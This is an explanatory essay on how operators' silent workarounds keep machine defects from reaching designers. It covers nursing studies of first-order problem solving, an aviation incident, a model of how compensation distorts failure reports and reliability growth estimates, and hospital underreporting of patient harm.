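# How operator workarounds hide machine flaws from the people who design them

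## What a workaround is, and what designers can see of it

A workaround is an informal procedure for getting a job done despite a defect or obstacle in a system. Nurses, pilots, accountants and programmers all use workarounds, and much everyday work would stop without them. But if an operator corrects a machine's fault every time it appears, the machine seems to work, and the people who could remove the fault may never learn that it exists.

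Suppose an office uses a scheduling program that fails to release memory it has finished using. The program becomes very slow after running for a day, and would crash after two. Somebody discovers that closing and reopening it makes it fast again, and within a few weeks everyone restarts it first thing in the morning, which takes a minute.

Information about the fault is lost at several points before it can reach the program's maker. The maker's automatic crash reporter has nothing to send, because nobody leaves the program running long enough for it to crash. The maker's usage log includes the restarts, but they look like any office's ordinary morning starts. One employee called the company's IT desk in the first week. The technician suggested a restart, which worked, and closed the ticket as solved in a system that the maker cannot read. Someone who joins the office in spring learns the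 restart along with the door code and has no reason to suspect a fault. So when the maker's engineers decide what to fix next, they see a program with a very low crash rate and a customer that never complains, and on that evidence they are right to work on something else.

The office is invented, but such trouble is common. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, asked 234 people to log every frustrating episode during one hour of their normal computer use. Participants lost between 11% and 20% of the hour, and about half of the episodes concerned performance. By their own account, 84% of the episodes had happened before, 87% might happen again, and 26% were problems they could not resolve. If they resolved the other 74%, then in at least 61% of all episodes (74 + 87 − 100) they got past the problem but thought it could come back, as in the office with its morning restart. The study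 probably also missed the most established workarounds, because people would not log a restart that no longer annoyed them.

People also spend little time on each problem. *Toward a more accurate view of when and how people seek help* (Novick, Elizalde and colleagues, 2007) combined 40 interviews with 11 observations of people at work. The people observed ran into a usability problem about once every 75 minutes, typically spent about a minute looking for a solution, and hardly used printed or online help.

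### Defects, shortcuts and silence

A *defect* here is a property of a machine that makes it fail, or need correcting, in some conditions of real use. The *operator* is whoever runs the machine in real work, and the *designer* is whoever can change it, whether a manufacturer, a procurement office or a software maker. A machine can meet its specification and still have a defect. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), a review that draws on more than 300 articles, mentions a company whose purchasing software may have worked exactly as specified but could not issue an order for zero dollars. Whenever a supplier offered something free, staff entered a price of five dollars.

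Many departures from procedure have nothing to do with defects. Alter also describes workers who repeatedly hit the return key to get through a compulsory computer course and go home. One way to tell a shortcut that saves effort from a workaround that corrects a defect is to ask what would have happened if the operator had followed the official procedure. Without the five-dollar entry, the purchase order could not have gone out at its true price. The workers in the computer course would have gone home later and perhaps learned something.

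The test does not always give a clear answer. Alter reports that in hospitals, accounting offices and factories, one person often logs on and co-workers then use the same session for their own transactions. That looks like a shortcut, but if logging on takes so long that a patient has to wait, the slow log-on is itself a defect. The distinction is still worth making where possible, because a shortcut is mostly evidence about people's priorities and the rules they work under. A researcher who counted every shortcut as a hidden machine fault would count far too many faults.

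*Silent compensation* occurs when an operator corrects for a defect and the correction reaches neither the designer nor any record the designer reads. Many workarounds are not silent. Under the IT Infrastructure Library, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, support teams are responsible for recording workarounds in a "Known Error Database". Occasionally a workaround becomes part of the product. *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani, 2025) describes an example from Eclipse, a programming tool. Its field for the maximum number of links between two items accepts only whole numbers, so programmers who meant "unlimited" began typing −1 or 1000, and the practice is now a documented feature.

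Many workarounds fall between those two cases, approved by someone other than the designer. A ward manager may teach a workaround to new staff, or a company's IT desk may list it among its known errors, without the software maker learning of it. A correction is silent if the person who could change the machine doesn't hear of it. A supervisor's approval may even make silence more likely, since an employee with official permission to restart the program has less reason to complain about it.

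That leaves *field data*, meaning everything designers learn from real use: failure reports, logs, maintenance records, complaints, ratings and accident findings. Each of these sources captures only some events. Logs contain only what a programmer chose in advance to record, users complain only when they are annoyed enough, and accident investigations happen only after accidents. A correction that works often meets none of these conditions, or is recorded as normal use, as the morning restart is.

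An experiment by Zaheri and colleagues also gives some idea of how readily people correct and carry on. They built three small data-entry programs, for exam grades, new employees and conference registrations, and asked 15 participants to type in prepared records without telling them that workarounds were the subject. Some records did not fit the forms, such as an exam total of 105 where grades normally stopped at 100. Participants gave up on 22 of 675 such records. For the rest, they changed the data to suit the form, gave a checkbox a meaning of their own, explained the difficulty in a comment box or, when nothing else worked, cut something out. In 88% of cases, a participant used the same type of workaround every time the same type of misfit came up. Participants also tended to get faster as they met the same kind of misfit again (the correlation was weak, about −0.38), so a designer who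 looked only at completion times would see users getting better at the program.

Of the 17 volunteers, two of whom took part only in a pilot, 14 had a background in computer science. The data were artificial, and people who know that researchers are watching may try harder than usual. Participants also used the comment boxes often, frequently to explain a change they had just made to the data, so whether operators stay silent may depend a good deal on whether they have an easy way to reach the designer.

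### Where the idea came from

Research on computing took up the notion in 1986, with Les Gasser's paper *The Integration of Computing and Routine Work*. Gasser studied how people in organisations cope with rigid and unreliable computing, and found that they do not use the systems as designers intended. Gasser defined working around as deliberately using computing in ways its designers did not plan for, or avoiding it and getting the work done by other means. One of the examples, which Alter retells, shows silent compensation. Engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold, and got right answers. Anyone who later opened the saved file would have seen a sound calculation for a cold pipe, with no sign of a fault in the software.

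Courtright and colleagues (1988) defined workarounds as nonstandard procedures that operators devise to make up for deficiencies in a system. Koopman and Hoffman (2003) defined them more broadly in *Work-arounds, make-work, and kludges*. They were writing for builders of intelligent systems, who they thought had yet to define these terms clearly (a kludge is a clumsy fix that nevertheless works). In their general sense, when something blocks a path to a goal, people work around it by using what they know to make another path. The obstacle can be a software bug, a company rule or a missing password. Koopman and Hoffman also noticed that people regard workarounds as temporary but often keep them for a long time.

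Alter's theory is wider still. It covers any goal-driven change to an existing way of working that is meant to get past a perceived obstacle, such as a mishap, an established practice or a manager's expectation. It excludes formal redesign projects, accidents and honest mistakes, but can include fraud by insiders. This breadth suits a general theory, but findings about workarounds in this sense do not necessarily apply to corrections of defects. Alter does mention the effect at issue here, that workarounds may obscure latent errors and inefficiencies that somebody should correct directly. This takes up part of one sentence, which also lists inaccurate data, exposure of private information and no later effect at all as possible consequences.

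All of these definitions start from the operator. Human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, described the designer's position. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, distinguish *work-as-imagined*, the assumptions people hold about how they and others do or should do a job, from *work-as-done*, how somebody actually does it. Designers have to build for the work they imagine, because the machine does not exist yet. Imagined and actual work always differ to some degree, and operators compensate for the difference.

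Hollnagel and Dekker illustrate this with a study by Cook and Woods of operating rooms with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart-bypass procedures. Staff could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the display unless it was set up first. So before each procedure technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window up on the screen. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A visitor who arrived during the operation would have seen a working monitor.

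Hollnagel and Dekker conclude from cases like this that systems mostly work because people compensate for deficiencies in the design. "Mostly" is a strong word for a claim based on case studies, since nobody has counted how many machines would fail if their operators stopped helping. A few good cases, such as the operating-room monitor, are enough to support the weaker claim that some machines that look sound depend on their operators' help.

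Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, describes how new technology brings both new capabilities and new complexities. Practitioners are responsible for the results, so they adapt, either to exploit the capabilities or to work around the complexities. Failures occur only occasionally, when an adaptation is incomplete or brittle. The adaptations hide the complexities from designers and from people who review a failure afterwards, so the reviewers attribute the failure to human error. The *law of fluency* is the general principle that skilled work hides the difficulty it overcomes. When an expert makes a hard task look easy, onlookers attribute the ease to the task or the machine.

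Woods derived the sequence from observational studies in many fields, so it describes a recurring pattern without giving a rate. Researchers still have to establish case by case how often adaptations hide a defect, and from whom.

### The case for workarounds

Workarounds are not bad in themselves. The operating-room technicians gave the anaesthetists a display they could use, and a rule against reconfiguring the monitor would have left patients worse off. Hollnagel and Dekker point to ample evidence that departing from procedure can be safer than following it, particularly in situations the procedure's writers did not foresee. *Heroes or villains?*, a slide on the website of AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, asks whether workarounds may be the right choice when the technology does not suit the situation, and whether they are symptoms of an underlying problem, poor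 design.

Even if workarounds are symptoms, they are also useful to designers. Zaheri and colleagues argue that workarounds expose missing features and badly fitting workflows, and their participants suggested specific changes to the forms. The design theorist Donald Norman, whom Alter quotes, called hacks and workarounds the soul of innovation. He thought that observing them was easy, but that it was hard to recognise what is new in them and know what to do about it. Observing them is easy for somebody in the room, but the maker of the scheduling program is not there and has only a log of morning starts.

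So a workaround can either inform a designer or mislead one. The −1 in Eclipse ended up in the documentation, while the cold pipes looked like any other pipes in the saved files. In both cases the operators solved their problem. Part of the difference must come from the operators, who tend to fix the immediate problem and get back to work (researchers call this first-order problem solving). Another part comes from failure reports, which can cover only the failures that nobody corrected and that somebody then bothered to report. Some of it may also come from designers, who can know about a defect and still leave it alone, in which case the workaround has hidden nothing. The question is when successful correction keeps designers from learning what they need to know.

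## Why operators fix the problem and do not report it

*Fix and forget or fix and report* (Hewitt and Chreim, 2015) includes a nurse educator's account of dry alcohol swabs at a teaching hospital in Ontario. A nurse opens several dry swabs before finding a wet one on the fifth or sixth try, then uses it and gets on with the day. The educator said that somebody finally came and asked why all the swabs were coming up dry.

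By then, many nurses had presumably met the same problem. Each noticed the dry swab, opened more until one was wet, and then either went back to work or took a few more minutes to tell someone. When nurses make that choice, they already have a wet swab for their patient, so a report would mostly help other people on other days.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, distinguished two responses to a problem. In *first-order problem solving*, workers get what they need to finish the task and leave the cause alone. In *second-order problem solving*, they also remove the cause themselves or tell somebody who can. The distinction follows an older one by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön between correcting a result and questioning the routine that produced it.

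### Twenty-six nurses in nine hospitals

Anita Tucker had worked in quality improvement for a brand of cake frosting, where even a simple change suggested by people on the line, such as larger type on the recipe cards, took great effort to make. Later, as a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, she followed 26 nurses in nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours. She and Amy Edmondson then interviewed twelve nurses at seven of the hospitals. They chose every hospital except the first for its reputation for excellent nursing.

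The researchers recorded 194 process failures. They classed 166 (86%) as problems, meaning that something the nurse needed was missing, late, broken or wrong, or that something was in the way. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks that somebody did wrongly or needlessly when existing information could have prevented it. In 43% of the errors the work was unnecessary, as when nurses began moving a patient to another unit before hearing that the surgeons had changed their minds. Another 39% were the observed nurse's own mistakes, and 18% were other people's. The method partly explains the small number of errors, because people do not notice their own errors while making them and the researchers were watching from the nurses' side.

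For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. A night nurse who ran out of clean linen, for example, walked to another unit and took some of theirs. For the remaining 7%, about twelve problems, the nurses did something that counted as second-order problem solving under a generous definition, which required only that they call someone's attention to what had happened. They did this about once in every 20 hours of observation.

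In one case, a nurse new to intensive care moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward and left the child in the specialised intensive-care bed, although the ward's nurse objected that the bed had to go back. When intensive care staff phoned half an hour later to ask for it, the ward nurse returned the bed and also phoned their manager, so that the manager could explain the rule to the new nurse. She began the call by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

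Nurses did ask for help with 42% of the problems, but from people they were close to rather than those best placed to correct the cause. A friend on the next ward can lend linen but probably has no say in how much linen the laundry delivers.

The 93% in the 2003 paper is a share of problems, but ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving*, an article of safety advice for health workers, gives it as 93% of all nurses, which would mean that 24 of the 26 never reported anything. The paper does not show how the twelve or so reports were spread among the nurses. Several articles draw on the same fieldwork. *Managing routine exceptions* (2002), for instance, has the same 239 hours and 26 nurses, so its agreement with the 2003 paper is not independent confirmation.

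The 93% figure has other limits. One small community hospital supplied 34% of the observation hours, although Tucker and Edmondson thought its incidents were typical of the rest. The figure also covers only what nurses did during the observed shift, and some who said nothing may have reported the problem before. A nurse who complained about the linen in March without result, then fetched some in April without telling anyone, would count as a first-order problem solver in April.

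Hewitt and Chreim found the same pattern ten years later in another hospital, using another method, which is better evidence that it is general. They interviewed 40 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff about problems they could fix on the spot. Most described fixing a problem and forgetting it, and only a few mentioned also reporting it. The study covered one department, and interviews cannot measure how often staff fix problems without reporting them.

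### What a report costs, and who gains

Tucker and Edmondson counted 194 failures in 239 hours, or about 6.5 per eight-hour shift, and estimated that nurses lost 33 minutes a shift to failures that the hospital could have removed. These figures suggest that a typical fix took roughly five minutes. In the Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002), Tucker said that documenting a problem could take as long as seven minutes, while nurses' average task took two. Even a two-minute phone call to report a problem meant choosing to give up time that a nurse would miss at the end of the shift.

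Suppose a fault takes up five minutes each time and a written report takes seven. If the report were certain to end the fault, the nurse would come out ahead after avoiding it twice. But if only one report in ten leads to a change (an invented but plausible figure), the nurse would have to expect 14 more encounters with the fault for the report to be worth the time. On a ward where 20 nurses all meet the fault, the same report would be expected to save more time than it takes if each of them would otherwise meet it just once more. So a report can save the ward time overall and still be a poor use of time for the nurse who writes it. That nurse and the waiting patient lose time now, while most of the benefit goes to other nurses, later patients and the hospital's budget.

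Nurses have little time to report failures. *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing* (Tucker and Spear, 2006) records complete shifts by 11 nurses, minute by minute. The nurses met an average of 8.4 failures per eight hours and stayed 45 minutes after the shift without pay. At seven minutes per report, reporting all of these failures would have taken another 59 minutes.

People report many failures when reporting is easier. In *Real-Time Reporting of Small Operational Failures in Nursing Care*, Stevens and Ferrer (2016) gave nursing staff on five units in Texas a small card for recording each failure as it happened. Over 429 shifts, 160 people recorded 2,391 failures. That was 5.6 per twelve hours, or 3.7 per eight, less than half the rate that Tucker and Spear had observed, though the hospitals were different, so the comparison is loose. Stevens and Ferrer suggest that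 even a card is a burden in the middle of work. They also suggest three reasons that have nothing to do with time: staff may no longer notice common problems, may regard the workaround as the solution, and may not want to record things that make their unit look bad.

### Pride, blame and reports that changed nothing

Seven of nine nurses told Tucker and Edmondson that they found it gratifying to work around an obstacle. The nurse who fetched linen from another unit was proud that she brings back several sets, including some for her colleagues. This was kind, but it left the other unit short of linen.

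Managers often encouraged this self-reliance. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone, and asking for help was likely to look like incompetence. One said that if she took a small problem to her manager, she would be told to solve it herself. Reporting can also bring punishment. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies a culture of penalising staff as a major deterrent to reporting. Some industries have set up protected reporting schemes to reduce the fear of punishment.

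Experience can also discourage operators from reporting. "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying," a nurse told Tucker and Edmondson. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* collected comments from 52 health workers who saw shortcomings in how their reports were handled. The most common complaint, with 19 of 65 mentions, was that reports rarely led to any change. Another 12 mentions concerned the lack of feedback, and seven concerned blame or fear of consequences. The questions were about the handling of reports, so they probably drew more complaints about handling than about fear. But these workers had used the system, and if they conclude that another report is unlikely to achieve much, they may well be right.

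Operators often don't weigh whether to report a problem. Many of the staff Hewitt and Chreim interviewed did not think of a problem as reportable once they had dealt with it. In one case, a patient received short-acting insulin instead of the long-acting kind. The team caught the mistake early and found the patient's blood sugar normal, and a resident concluded that there was nothing to report. A nurse said an illegible prescription did not need a report if a phone call to the doctor cleared it up before it affected the patient. Other problems were so frequent that they had become part of the job. Another resident said radiology requests got lost "all the time", and staff began delivering them by hand.

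In the insulin case, the patient was fine because the team acted quickly, and the resident then treated the good outcome as a reason not to report. By that standard, the better people are at correcting a fault, the less often it will seem worth reporting. A few interviewees used a different standard. One physician thought staff should file a report whenever two patients with the same last name were side by side, even if no one had mixed them up yet.

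### How quick fixes keep the cause in place

Tucker and Edmondson combined these pressures in a feedback model, a diagram in which each arrow means that one thing raises or lowers another. In the short loop at its centre, an obstacle prompts a quick fix, which removes the obstacle and lets the nurse return to the patient. System theorists call this a balancing loop because, like a thermostat, it keeps bringing things back to normal. The fix leaves the cause of the obstacle in place, so the same obstacle can return the next day and prompt the same fix.

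Other arrows show how quick fixes make a lasting repair less likely. Quick fixes take time that the nurse might have spent finding the cause. They are also satisfying, which makes nurses less inclined to involve anyone else. Over months they exhaust nurses, who then do even less about causes. As nurses remove fewer causes, more obstacles appear and require more quick fixes. From day to day, the ward seems to be in balance because the patients get their care.

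The loop can also increase reporting. If the hospital acts on a report and the obstacle stops appearing, nurses have more time and more reason to report the next one. From this point of view, Tucker and Edmondson's ideal employee is a "noisy complainer". They therefore want managers to be on the ward during every shift, make it safe to speak up, and act on what they hear.

The model is a hypothesis built from observation and interviews, and nobody measured the strength of any of its arrows. Shift records give good support for the arrow for time, but the one for burnout rests mostly on what tired nurses said about their work, and the study did not follow wards long enough to watch burnout build up. Researchers can still test one of the model's predictions. If successful quick fixes take away the pressure to deal with causes, people should say more about a failure when it is harder to fix.

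### Making the workaround harder

Tucker tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in *Management Science* as *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees’ Response to Operational Failures*. Hospital nurses were asked to administer medication, but the experimenters had left out two of the supplies they needed without telling them. Nurses could get the missing items from a small satellite pharmacy, and were randomly assigned to work near it (the easy condition) or far from it (the difficult condition). Both conditions also included substitute supplies that would work but were risky and against policy. The experimenters recorded how each nurse dealt with the missing supplies and whether the nurse contributed an idea for improvement.

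In the difficult condition, the proper supplies were a long walk away. This made nurses more likely to contribute an idea and less likely to use a workaround that complied with policy.

A second experiment varied both the difficulty of the workaround and the nurse's access to the process owner, the person responsible for the failed process. When the workaround was difficult, nurses with good access were more likely to choose a policy-compliant workaround than those with poor access. This result concerns which workaround nurses chose, so it does not establish that access alone brings in more ideas.

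Tucker and Edmondson showed how rarely nurses with real patients told anyone about a problem, but every nurse they watched was under pressure from time, pride and management at once, so they could not separate the causes. In the laboratory experiments, the same supplies were missing in both conditions and participants were randomly assigned to walk or not, so the difference in the ideas they offered must come from the difficulty of the fix. But offering an idea to an experimenter is easier than taking one to a manager who has said to solve it yourself, and no patient is waiting in the laboratory. The experiments therefore show that the difficulty of the fix is one cause of silence, but not how much of the silence on a ward it explains.

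The paper concludes that hospitals could learn more about failures by deliberately making them difficult to work around, provided that staff have easy access to process owners. That seems a risky way to gather information. If access is worse than planned, nurses will reach for the forbidden supplies, and patients will bear the consequences. Easier reporting, as with the Texas cards, seems better to try first. The finding also implies that designers are least likely to hear about the faults that are easiest to work around, even when those faults are as serious as the ones people complain about.

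### Are the problems too small to report?

Perhaps nurses don't report these problems because few seem worth reporting. Tucker agreed in the Harvard Gazette interview that many were minor. A hospital that received a report on every missing towel might also have trouble finding the reports that mattered. On the Texas units, the ten most common failures made up only 32% to 43% of the total, and the rest were a wide range of rare ones. One nurse told Hewitt and Chreim that if staff reported every wrong bag of fluid they picked up and put back, they would drown in paperwork.

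In Tucker and Spear's records, the most common named categories of failure were medication (1.5 per shift), doctors' orders (1.4), supplies, including patients' meals (1.2), staffing (1.2) and equipment (1.1). Tucker and Edmondson saw a patient spend an extra night in intensive care, which they estimated cost $1,500 to $2,000 a day, because a preparatory drug had arrived too late for the next procedure. Nurses in the study repeatedly searched the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborn babies' ankles. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that small delays like these cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time alone.

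People also did not sort problems by how dangerous they were. The insulin mix-up was a serious mistake, but nobody reported it because the patient was not harmed. In the laboratory, the nurses' willingness to suggest an improvement changed with the distance to the pharmacy. A longer walk took more effort for the nurse, but the failure was equally serious for the patient at either distance.

Operators are also poorly placed to decide what is trivial, because each sees only a small share of the cases. A nurse who opens one dry swab cannot tell whether one packet is bad or the whole delivery is, but someone who received reports from every ward could tell at once. Similarly, if a machine misbehaves once a month in each of a thousand hospitals, each operator has good reason to regard it as a fluke, and only the maker could see a pattern.

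In Tucker and Spear's surveys, however, managers seemed to have a fair idea of how often things went wrong, though only 26% of those surveyed replied. Across 48 nursing units, nurses reported 4.5 failures per shift in the five main categories and managers estimated 5.7, while direct observation of a separate, small group had found 6.4. Even managers who know how often failures happen may not know the causes, and a ward manager usually cannot redesign the pharmacy's deliveries or an infusion pump.

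### Pilots and soldiers

Tucker and Edmondson expected their findings about nurses to apply to other people who do complex work in front of those they serve, including airline crews, firefighters, police officers and repair technicians. They based this on similarities between the jobs and had no data from those other jobs. Most of what the nurses worked around was a missing drug, order or supply, and the person who could put that right often worked in the same building. But the designer of a machine usually works for another company, so a report usually has to reach someone outside the operator's workplace.

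A case from aviation shows similar incentives with higher stakes. BEA's *Serious incident to the Cessna 525 registered F-HGPG operated by Valljet*, by France's air accident investigators, describes a business jet flight from Paris to Geneva in January 2022. During the climb, the captain's airspeed indicator became erratic. The crew briefly flew by hand, switched the autopilot to a different mode and kept climbing. Later the two altimeters disagreed. The crew checked with air traffic control, but the controller's screen showed the altitude the aircraft transmitted, which was wrong. The jet then passed an estimated 665 feet vertically and 1.5 nautical miles horizontally from an airliner. No collision alarm sounded, because the alarm systems used the same false altitude.

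The fault had already occurred on this aircraft in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The investigators found that the company's crews failed to enter faults in the technical logbook, and that some still failed to do so after the near miss. The company also wanted its flight managers to confirm a fault before anyone recorded it. BEA recommended that captains record faults immediately after each flight, without waiting for approval or fearing restrictive measures.

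Filippo (2024), in *When Problem-Solving Undermines Safety*, connects this case with the research on nurses. Some of the company's freelance captains were believed to hold back reports that would ground an aircraft, for fear of getting no more flights. They stood to lose much more than seven minutes by reporting. But pilots also have a logbook in front of them and a legal duty to use it, while nurses with a dry swab have neither. We cannot tell from one company which of these pressures is usually stronger in aviation.

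Soldiers, who are not on Tucker and Edmondson's list, also work under pressure, depend on others for their equipment, take pride in coping, and are far from the makers of their weapons. But an army can order its units to inspect a weapon and report what they find. It would be a mistake to apply the 93% to soldiers, or to people who reword a failed request to an AI assistant instead of sending feedback. In all these cases, though, once the fix has worked, the operator has finished the job and still has a report to write for somebody else's benefit.

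## How compensation changes the failure counts

If operators correct a fault and tell nobody, its designer receives fewer reports than the fault deserves, and simple arithmetic shows how many fewer. Suppose operators use a machine N times. The *trigger rate* p is the share of uses in which a defect shows itself. The *compensation rate* c is the share of those occasions on which an operator corrects the problem before it counts as a failure, and the *reporting rate* r is the share of uncorrected failures that somebody reports to the designer. The number of reports to expect is then

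N × p × (1 − c) × r

This formula and the numbers worked with it below are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose a machine with two defects is used 10,000 times, and half of all uncorrected failures are reported. Defect A causes a failure in 2% of uses, but operators correct 95% of these failures with a quick restart. Defect B causes a failure in only 0.2% of uses, but these failures have no easy remedy, so operators correct 10% of them.

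| | Times it arises | Corrected | Uncorrected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect A | 200 | 190 | 10 | 5 |
| Defect B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 9 |

A designer who works on the most-reported defects first will start with B, although A is ten times as common. A produces fewer reports than B only when operators correct more than 91% of its occurrences. If they corrected only half, A would still produce 50 reports.

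B may still deserve priority. It caused 18 failures to A's ten, so it does more damage if corrections cost nothing and operators always keep making them. But operators also made 190 corrections for A and only two for B. If failures from either defect cost the same, A costs more overall unless one failure costs more than 23.5 times as much as one correction. The designer cannot make this comparison because the reports do not include the corrections.

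The formula also assumes that operators never report a problem they have corrected. The hospital staff Hewitt and Chreim studied came close to that, but even a few exceptions would change the ranking. If operators told the designer about just over 2% of their corrections, A would gain four reports and tie with B.

### Fewer reports from an unchanged machine

Operators usually get better at correcting a fault as they get used to it. Suppose they correct A 80% of the time at first and 95% of the time a few months later. Reports per 10,000 uses fall from 20 to 5, while the machine still goes wrong 200 times. If the designer released an unrelated update in between, people would probably attribute the drop to the update.

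If a third of the operators leave and their replacements correct A only half the time, the average compensation rate drops back to 80%, and reports rise from 5 to 20. The designer may look for a bad batch of parts or a mistake in the latest update, even though the machine hasn't changed. Reports could rise even more if the newcomers also report more of their failures because they haven't yet learned that people regard this failure as normal.

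Failure counts are most sensitive to operators' skill when operators correct nearly every failure. If the compensation rate for A falls from 95% to 90%, its uncorrected failures double, from 10 to 20. The same five-point drop for B, from 10% to 5%, raises its uncorrected failures only from 18 to 19. So when operators compensate for most of a defect's failures, a change in the number of reports may reflect a change in the workforce more than a change in the machine.

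### How learning can pass for reliability growth

Engineers have standard methods for interpreting a falling failure count. In the US Department of Defense's traditional process, they test a system, analyse its failures, fix the causes and test again. *Reliability growth models* use the timing of failures to estimate how much the system has improved. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the department uses these models to plan tests, track progress and predict when a system will meet its requirement.

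The models go back to J. T. Duane, who studied development tests of aircraft accessories in 1964. He calculated a running average of the time between failures by dividing the accumulated test time by the number of failures. When he plotted this average against test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points tended to fall on a straight line. A steeper line means faster improvement. *Duane plots*, in the engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a 1,500-hour test with eight failures. The running average rose from 33 hours to 187, and the line had a slope of 0.437. The handbook's estimate for the end of the test is higher, at about 333 hours between failures, because the running average still includes the early failures.

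The Crow-AMSAA model, named after a statistician and the US Army analysis office that popularised it, turns Duane's line into a statistical model in which failures occur at random at a rate of αt^(−β). Here t is the accumulated test time, α sets the overall level and β is the slope of Duane's line. The National Research Council describes the model as the department's industry standard.

Suppose defect A causes nearly all of a machine's failures, and the crews' compensation rate rises smoothly from 80% to 95%. The machine still goes wrong once in every 50 uses, but failures become four times rarer, and the average interval between them grows from 250 uses to 1,000. If accumulated use grows tenfold over that period, β is about 0.6, and if it grows a hundredfold, β is about 0.3 (10 to the power 0.6 and 100 to the power 0.3 are both about 4). NIST's rule of thumb is that virtually all reliability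 improvement tests have slopes between 0.3, which indicates a minimally effective test, and 0.6, which is close to the best that engineers achieve. So crews who learned quickly could make an unchanged machine look like the product of an excellent engineering programme.

The mistake comes from an assumption about why failures become rarer. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a companion page on the model, assumes that engineers keep improving the system during the test and that the failure rate stays at its last, improved level once they stop. But if the improvement came from the crew, the rate will stay at that level only while the crew remains.

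The National Research Council points out that reliability growth models generally assume that only the design changes between tests. Its examples of where this causes trouble concern test conditions. A system whose faults were fixed after a cold test may seem less reliable when it is next tested in heat, despite having fewer faults. A more experienced crew also breaks the assumption, but makes the system look more reliable. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software maker's manual, defines reliability growth to exclude temporary fixes. It also describes another kind of apparent growth, in which the weakest units fail early and drop out, so the remaining ones look like a better design.

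A newer kind of model treats each failure mode separately and lowers the estimated failure rate in a step when engineers remove one. This at least ties every improvement to a particular design change. But engineers have to see a failure before they can remove its cause, and the Council warns that reliability projections are too high if they ignore failure modes that testing has not revealed. A fault that the test crew corrected every time could easily be one of these.

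According to GlobalSpec's summary of a US military handbook, reliability grows in steps that match design changes, and the smooth curve shows only what to expect on average. Analysts could therefore compare the dates of failures with the dates of design changes. If failures became rarer while the design stayed the same, the operators or their working conditions may have changed. With only eight failures in 1,500 hours, though, a step is hard to distinguish from a gradual decline.

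The models' assumptions imply a bias from learning, but not how large it is in practice. In a development test, engineers do change the design, and they may be standing next to the crew when it restarts the machine. The bias is probably larger in field data, where operators have months to learn and nobody is watching. For other reasons, the Council's panel did not support using these models to predict reliability without thorough validation, which it expected to show that they fail beyond the very near future.

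### What the designer cannot work out from reports

We would expect five reports in 10,000 uses from defect A. We would expect the same number from a defect that arises in 0.1% of uses and that operators never correct, if half of the failures lead to a report. A defect that arises in 20% of uses would also give five reports if operators corrected 95% of the cases and reported 5% of the rest. The expected number of reports depends only on the product p × (1 − c) × r, which is 0.05% in all three cases.

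More reports of the same kind would not help the designer tell a rare fault from one that disrupts every fifth use. A million uses would produce about 500 reports, enough to estimate the product precisely but not p, c and r individually. In statistical terms, the three are not separately identifiable from such data.

To separate them, the designer needs a second source that counts something else. An observer who watched 500 uses would expect to see A about ten times, with nine or ten corrections, and could roughly estimate p and c. The designer could then work out r from the reports. Observation is less useful for B, which would probably appear only once in 500 uses.

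Hospitals have a second, cheaper source of data in their patients' records. Researchers can review them afterwards, count the cases in which care harmed a patient, and check how many appear in the hospital's reporting system.

### How much harm hospitals report

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm among the same 795 patients at three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Reviewers searched the records for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote, and investigated each one. They found 354 harmful events. An automated check of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or 1% of the 393 total.

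The reviewers counted harm whether or not anyone could have prevented it, and only six of the 393 events were device failures, so most had little to do with machine defects. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the review method, also helped fund the study. But a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in the *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, reached a similar conclusion, finding that voluntary reporting picks up about 4% as many events as this kind of record review.

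The US health department's inspector general found more reporting in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that reporting systems captured 14% of harmful events. According to hospital administrators, staff had not considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were kinds of events that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

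A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), examined 266 events. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, and the inspector general could not tell for another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals definitely captured the remaining 35% or so. That is higher than the earlier 14%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the new one includes other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. If the reporting rate really had risen from 14% to 35%, the same amount of harm would have produced two and a half times as many reports, and anyone who judged safety by the number of reports would have thought that care was getting worse.

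Some of this information also stays inside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had captured 94 events and were required to report 15 of them to Medicare's administrators or to state authorities, but they reported five.

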